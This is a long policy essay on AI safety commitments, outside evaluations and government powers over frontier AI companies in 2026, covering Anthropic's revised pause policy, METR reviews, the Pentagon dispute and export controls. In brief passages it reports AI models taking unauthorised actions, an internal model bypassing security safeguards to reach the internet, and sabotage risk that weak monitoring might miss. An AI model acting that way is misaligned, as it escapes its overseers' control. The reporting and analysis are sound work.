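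| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. | It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but won't necessarily delay. |

None of this covers the case that led Anthropic to change the policy, in which a competitor is close behind and the competitor's safeguards are weak or impossible to judge. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also expects that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

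In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), say they disliked the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act, whereas a report that admits high risk while defending deployment won't draw the same attention. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause. Since version 2, a footnote had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same thresholds without equivalent ones. They prefer an open admission that the company wouldn't pause to a promise it would probably not keep. They also value the new information about internal models, though Anthropic still mostly marks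 "its own homework".

Williams and Freund make a persuasive case for honesty, but the change did more than make an old exception visible. As they point out, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or far behind. Most of the time, nobody can tell what rivals are doing. The old rule favoured caution in that situation, whereas the new one favours carrying on.

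### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

Other developers have their own exceptions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change. It also said it would remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, where it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

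OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of these because they include a minimum standard, but that minimum is only slightly above the standard of the least careful company. If every developer followed OpenAI's rule, one reckless competitor could lower the standard for all of them. Anthropic's Appendix A can raise the company's standard when competitors are careful, but its second promise doesn't apply if there is even one developer whose safeguards nobody can assess.

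### Crossing the line

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has also changed. In version 2.2, the next threshold was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3.0 replaced it with a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In version 3.4, the threshold is either a set of models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Doubling the rate is a high bar. If extra compute and better methods together normally make AI systems nine times more powerful in a year, the systems would have to become 81 times more powerful in a year to meet it.

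The company crossed this threshold within months. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had done so. Anthropic based this on how fast it was advancing and on the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had done. It still did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold by itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had already raised the possibility. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

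Under version 2.2, once Anthropic crossed the entry-level line, it would have had to give the public an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Now it must pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, and publish a Risk Report that an outside expert reviews. It has to delay only in the first two situations in the table, and neither is easy to establish. Its chief executive says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

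### What outside checks found

The best evidence on how well Anthropic manages its risks comes from METR's reviews of its August 2026 *Risk Report*. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether Anthropic's AI systems might sabotage its work. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

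If limited capability keeps the risk low, the reassurance lasts only until the models improve. The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. To its credit, Anthropic did not block publication or remove anything.

Anthropic has since given evaluators more access. According to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, on 15 October 2026 the company gave six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that such evaluators also monitor how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and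 what the company uses its compute for. OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors, including METR, according to its announcement *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

The first results show how competition limits this kind of openness. METR shared its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but because of the redactions, a competitor deciding whether to trust Anthropic has to trust METR instead. An evaluator that works inside several companies might be able to vouch for each of them to the others without revealing anyone's secrets, and this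 may be more useful than the published reports.

### Is it safer to stay in front?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called the company "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and cited its decision to drop the pause (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, November 2026). The organisers had counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do. On the day of the share sale, more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on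 the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends staying at the frontier. He argues that the danger of AI depends on how people build it, and that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" by publishing methods that others can copy and attracting talented people who care about safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in those practices. He thinks a leading company has more influence of this kind, but grants that being ahead also speeds up the field. He also thinks stopping altogether would be undesirable because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

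Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety. Mowshowitz believes even the best safety practices are badly inadequate, which would make this a poor trade. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

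There is decent evidence that companies imitate each other's safety practices. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies like Anthropic's RSP within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these policies. But Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat version 3.0 of the RSP as permission to weaken their own promises. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up its competitors. The argument about authoritarian states supports Anthropic's place at the frontier only if Anthropic is safer than OpenAI and Google, since either of them could keep the United States ahead without Anthropic.

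### When companies have held back

At least two AI companies have given up an advantage by holding back a model, but both stopped holding back once others had caught up. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, after two graduate students had published a copy. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

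Refusing customers can last longer. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, and one of its executives told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The decision is good evidence that a company will give up money on principle, but much weaker evidence that a company will slow down, because denying AI to Chinese firms helps the American side of the race.

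The events of 2026 are more relevant because companies stopped work on their most advanced models. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet.

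On 30 November Anthropic announced a pause that, unlike these, did not follow an accident. It postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November until at least January, to improve alignment and protect the weights from theft. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also held back the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Anthropic won't use any model that advances the frontier for research on better models during the 14 days after training it.

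Amodei was right to call six weeks "very substantial", because a company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in that time. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as ruinous, though one morning's trading after a weekend of wild rumours is weak evidence. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its own Gemini models, so at least one competitor didn't appear to be slowing.

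Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, which it calls an experiment and says may get longer. For now, it is willing to wait about five times as long if its competitors must wait too, which gives a rough idea of how much competition matters.

### Slowing down together

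Many people inside the companies want that kind of joint restraint. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Critics answered that the companies could slow down by themselves. They have a point, since no law obliges a company to train its next model by a given date, and Anthropic later did delay. But the employees wanted the whole field to slow, and one company's delay might let a competitor take the lead. The employees probably have more leverage than they implied. If recruits can change a company's practices by explaining why they went elsewhere, a thousand existing staff can surely do more.

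On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar appeal, proposing shared safety standards and limits, adjusted over time, on how intelligent AI systems can become. Executives risk little by supporting a limit that may never become law. But if these statements are sincere, the companies are in a stag hunt, and promises that bind only if competitors make them too could help.

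OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to AGI first. A likely trigger was "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would decide whether a project qualified, which made the promise easy to avoid. Conditional promises would be stronger if an outside body announced when every party had signed and then checked that they complied. Many treaties similarly take effect only after enough states have ratified them.

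The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (meaning AI in general), of 29 September 2026, is the closest the industry has come to a joint commitment. It has six signatories and provides for several layers of control and audit. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. But there is no penalty for breaking it, and nobody is responsible for enforcing it. Such an accord can still help companies that would keep their word if they could see others doing the same, though it does little to restrain a company that would rather race regardless of what others do.

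Companies that wanted to go further would run into antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. An agreement to delay new models could look much like such a deal. Good intentions are not much of a defence. In 1978 an American engineers' society told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding to protect the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Court ruled that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

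There are good reasons for this strictness. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the manufacturers settled. An agreement about the pace of technology can delay safety improvements as easily as dangerous developments, and AI companies could use one to keep out new competitors.

Antitrust law still allows some cooperation. Each company can delay its own models, share safety research and join its competitors in lobbying for a legal limit. Congress can also exempt an agreement, as it did in the Defense Production Act of 1950 for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. It is legally riskier for a company to announce that it will slow down if others do, because a court might see this as an invitation to collude. Companies might therefore need the government's permission to slow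 down together, but antitrust law doesn't give a company an excuse not to slow down on its own.

### Two precedents from science

Physicists tried to hold back dangerous work in 1939 and failed. News that uranium atoms could split had spread that January. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, a bomb might be possible. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists keep such results to themselves so that Germany would not learn of them.

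Joliot-Curie's team published its discovery of the neutrons released when uranium splits in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found them too and were holding back their own papers, and their colleagues cabled Paris to ask the French to do the same. The French declined because some of the news was already out and they doubted that every laboratory would keep silent. On 22 April they published an estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per split, which was too high but made a chain reaction look possible. Within a week, German physicists in two cities had written to their government about uranium. The Americans saw no point in waiting and published as well.

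Szilard and his allies had more success in 1940, when a committee began to screen American papers before journals printed them. That June, the *Physical Review* still published the discovery of element 93, which pointed the way to plutonium. American work on uranium later almost disappeared from the journals, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed its absence and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

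The first attempt failed because one laboratory refused to cooperate. The later effort worked better because it needed the cooperation of physicists in only one country, during wartime, and a committee was in charge. But it did not prevent a bomb, and by then Szilard was urging the American government to build one before Germany did. AI companies that kept more of their research secret might similarly slow their rivals while continuing to race.

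Biologists did much better with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that they feared could create new diseases. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, but not the most dangerous experiments. The precautions they agreed on grew stricter with the risk, and included laboratory barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab.

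The circumstances at Asilomar were unusually favourable. The pause lasted only months, few laboratories could do the experiments, and hardly anyone was making money from them yet. The precautions were also fairly cheap. Biologists could use weakened bacteria, but nobody has a similarly simple way to make a powerful AI system safe to study. Asilomar did not restrain governments either. The Soviet Union sent scientists to the meeting while secretly using the new genetic techniques to develop biological weapons.

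The precautions also depended on scientists' goodwill only briefly. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned them into rules for the laboratories it funded, and any laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. Leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so no public funder has similar power over them.

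## What can governments already make AI companies do?

Governments have leverage over AI companies, even though they can't discipline them by withdrawing research grants. No American law requires a developer to get approval before it trains or releases a model, but in 2026 the Trump administration shut one developer out of military work, made it withdraw its two strongest models, and persuaded that developer's main rival to limit the release of a model. China's government has wider powers over its companies and faces fewer obstacles to using those powers.

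### American powers, from requests to seizure

The American government's main powers, in rough order of force, are:

| Power | What the government can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Ask for early access, tests or a delayed release | A company can refuse |
| Procurement | Choose its suppliers, set contract terms, and keep a product out of its own systems | It has to follow the procedures in the law, and the First Amendment forbids it to punish criticism |
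| Licensing | Require approval before a release | Congress would have to authorise it, and hasn't |
| Export orders | Require a licence before foreigners get a technology | They don't cover use by Americans or, as a rule, technology already published |
| Compelled production | Put its own orders first, or make a company accept a contract | It may not cover products the company doesn't offer |
| Seizure | Take over a company's facilities | It needs authority from Congress, and the government has to pay |

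Companies often comply with government requests because they know what might follow if they refuse. James Baker, a law professor and former military appeals judge, writes that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage".

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 is the US government's main power to compel production. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* points out that it covers more than military equipment. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) describes three powers that matter for AI. First, the government can require companies to fill its orders before others, which it regularly does, even for software. Second, it can make a company accept new contracts and can direct where goods and services go. Presidents have seldom used the second power since the Korean War, though Trump and Biden both used it for medical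 supplies during the pandemic. Third, it can demand information. Biden used the DPA in a 2023 order to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and model weights, but Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

It is unclear whether the DPA lets the government demand something a company doesn't sell. If officials wanted Claude without Anthropic's restrictions on its use, they could argue that they were buying the same product on different terms, and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the law arguably favours them. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would look much more like a demand for a new product, and would also raise the unsettled question of whether decisions about training are speech. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and one judge refused to order it because Congress had chosen not to grant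 that power. The FBI was relying on a weaker law than the DPA, so the case is only a rough guide.

The leading case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave Truman that power. In a concurring opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president defies Congress.

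Under *Youngstown*, a president can seize property only with Congress's permission. The original DPA let the president requisition property for defence, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. A section of the 1948 draft law, still in force, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress wrote it with mines and factories in mind, and nobody knows how a court would apply it to a data centre or a set of model weights.

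### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

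Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had never addressed. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that these concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they wanted an exception.

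The Pentagon was right that it can't run a military operation if it has to ask a supplier for permission. But it could have bought from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Hegseth instead gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. As Rozenshtein pointed out, these threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

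| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company. | Posts on social media |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. | Two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| 9 March | Anthropic went to court in California and Washington, D.C. | A separate case under each law |
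| Late March | The California court blocked the sanctions for the time being. | Preliminary injunction |
| 8 April | The Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. | Order under § 4713 |
| 27 August | The California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. | Summary judgment, including on § 3252 |
| 25 September | The appeals court upheld the designation, 2–1. | Judgment under § 4713 |
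| 13 October | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. | Petition for rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. The Pentagon's entire case for such a risk was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it couldn't trust the company. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say he thought they were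 "very close" on a new contract.

The appeals court gave the Pentagon far more latitude. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*) and held that Hegseth had broken neither the procurement law nor the Constitution.

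The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different procurement laws, but they also differed about the Constitution. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the ruling stands, other suppliers will have reason to worry. The trade group CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk.

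For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems. Hegseth's much broader ban on contractors was always legally weak. The government's lawyer conceded at a hearing on 24 March that the post announcing it had no legal effect, S&P Global reported. But sanctions can evidently do a lot of damage before a court finds them unlawful. By the time of the hearing, 25 days after the post, Anthropic had told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

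Supporters of the Pentagon say the dispute is about who decides how the military uses AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the armed forces can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Rozenshtein argues more convincingly that Congress should have set rules for military AI, so that neither Hegseth nor Amodei had to. Without such rules, the government used its buying power to remove two restrictions on AI, one of which protected Americans from their own government.

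### The export order of 12 June

The second case began with Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and limited it to defensive security work. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to let the government examine such models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order left officials to define which models it covered, using a classified test of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order also described the scheme as voluntary and ruled out any mandatory licence.

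A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls. The letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Under American export law, showing a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it.

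Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer to make sure it complied with the order. Americans lost access too, although the order was about foreigners. A company that could reliably check its customers' nationality might have kept serving Americans, so the same order might have less effect next time.

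The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes it as a possible "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, that adversaries might exploit. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the decision apparently followed a report from Amazon and rested on no formal tests or agreed thresholds. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public notice and court review, which makes them quick to impose and hard to challenge.

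Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June after Anthropic added more safeguards, and the company restored access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The models had been unavailable to the public for 19 days.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

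### Licensing without a licensing law

Within six weeks of Trump signing an order that ruled out licensing, two leading companies had waited for official permission to offer their best models to the public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. The Center is left-leaning, but the charge also came from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted that the voluntary scheme would prove involuntary and, the day OpenAI limited its release, claimed to have been right.

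The administration finished its testing framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to see it, or whether companies could share their models with other governments. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials were still refusing to release details. There may be good reasons to keep a test for cyberweapons secret, but it is harder to see why a company's rights under the framework, or the grounds on which officials can delay a model's release, should be.

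"De facto licensing" is a fair name for what happened in June and July, but it is less clear that it describes a lasting system. Both known cases happened within a month, and any later ones may not be public. An ordinary licence also has published criteria and a way to appeal. The June arrangement had neither, so it gave officials the power of a licensing authority without giving companies those protections.

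It is unclear whether the government could legally compel a company that refused to cooperate. Just Security argues that courts would immediately block a mandatory licensing scheme that had no law behind it. Even a law might conflict with the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and advises Congress to include protections as if they were.

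Open-weight models are even harder to control. The White House left them out of its framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and a voluntary arrangement with American developers was never likely to work on Chinese ones. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in a day because it kept the weights on computers it controlled, but nobody could have withdrawn a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

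### China's powers over its companies

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Most chatbots fall into this category. The rules also require content to reflect "core socialist values". They do not apply to models that a company develops and uses internally, so they give the government little formal control over research.

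The Chinese state has plenty of informal control over companies. A 2017 law obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a decade-long effort to get civilian technologies such as AI to the armed forces faster. Regulators can also act against a company with little warning. In November 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position could not expect a judge to rule that the government had retaliated against it.

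Beijing also controls exports. In 2020 it restricted exports of recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that a company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Lutnick's letter was much stricter, because it stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models at all. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the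 Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Beijing has little choice, since it can't recall weights that people around the world have downloaded. The draft proposes a simplified licence for future open-source exports. If officials applied it to new open-weight models, they could stop a dangerous one before its developer published it, which the American framework doesn't provide for. But a simplified procedure suggests that Beijing wants most such releases to go ahead, and Chinese companies use them to compete with American rivals.

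### How much governments depend on the companies

Governments can give AI companies orders, but they can't easily do without the companies. Segal notes that the American government spent about $3.3 billion on non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The companies also understand their models better than regulators do, so officials may not see a dangerous breakthrough coming. For example, the warning that apparently prompted the June order came from another company, which is a major investor in Anthropic.

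The Pentagon's behaviour also showed how much it needed Anthropic. Segal points out that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran when Hegseth designated the company a risk. Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude. By April, according to news reports Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, less than two months after Trump had ordered every agency to drop Anthropic's products.

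The government depends on the industry more than on any single company. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because, as he told its executives, he had "many other vendors to choose from". Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. If they had all insisted on Anthropic's two restrictions, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse. Competition between companies therefore weakens their position against the government, just as it weakens their promises to be careful. Some employees of OpenAI and Google saw a common interest and filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

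Companies also help write the rules. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

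After the events of June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. The Center for American Progress, which is not an industry ally, also wants courts to be able to review any restriction on a model. The weak point in Anthropic's bill is the word "imminent". A model that could help its developer build a far more dangerous successor might be the most important one to stop, but the government would struggle to prove that the catastrophe was imminent. It would also need evidence held mostly by the company it was trying to stop.

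### Stopping a release and controlling the danger

The June order probably did some good. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before the government let the models return, and OpenAI gave officials and selected partners access to GPT-5.6 before its public release. But the administration hasn't published its standards, so outsiders can't tell whether the new safeguards removed a serious danger or only satisfied the officials involved. The delay also lasted only nineteen days, while Anthropic later postponed its own training by at least six weeks.

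The government intervened at a late stage. Release matters a great deal for misuse, because that is when criminals can get hold of a model, but loss of control could begin earlier, while a company is training a model or using it to do research. Executive Order 14409 mainly covers cyberattacks and access before release, and neither it nor Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to stop training or to show that its models were aligned. The letter did bar Anthropic's foreign staff from the models, which could have disrupted research, but a researcher's nationality has nothing to do with whether a model is safe.

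Secret, case-by-case control also makes the concentration of power worse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but keeps it from the Democrats. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it would be hard to find out under an unpublished framework, and the same administration had just punished a company for criticising it.

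A government in an AI race also has reasons to keep any interruption of its companies brief. Within weeks of the new restrictions, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Trump's memorandum of 5 June had already directed agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The officials who decide whether a model is safe enough to release therefore work for a government that is eager to use it.

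The 2026 cases show that Washington can interrupt a release and hurt a company badly, but not that it can control how safely companies develop AI. It might get closer by using one of its less forceful powers, the DPA's authority to demand information. Officials could use it to learn what companies are training, how far AI is automating their research and the results of their safety tests before a model is ready to release. Trump gave up that use of the DPA in January 2025, but Congress or a later president could bring it back.

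## Would a nationalised AI programme govern the technology better?

If Washington can delay a release but can't control how companies develop AI, it could take over the development. Some supporters of a nationalised programme want to beat China, while others want to make AI safer or to take money and power away from a few executives.

### The main designs

The best-known design for a nationalised AI programme is mainly a forecast. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge their efforts "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), perhaps in a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, and the Pentagon to deal with them much as it does with Boeing. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and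 power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Allies would join on the model of the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner thinks government control is coming whether people like it or not, and that nobody has done much to make sure it will be competent.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* invokes the Manhattan Project, but its proposal is less drastic and would let companies keep their models. It asks Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of the two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act. The recommendation's stated goal is "racing to and acquiring" AGI, but it includes no safety conditions and doesn't mention who would control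 the result.

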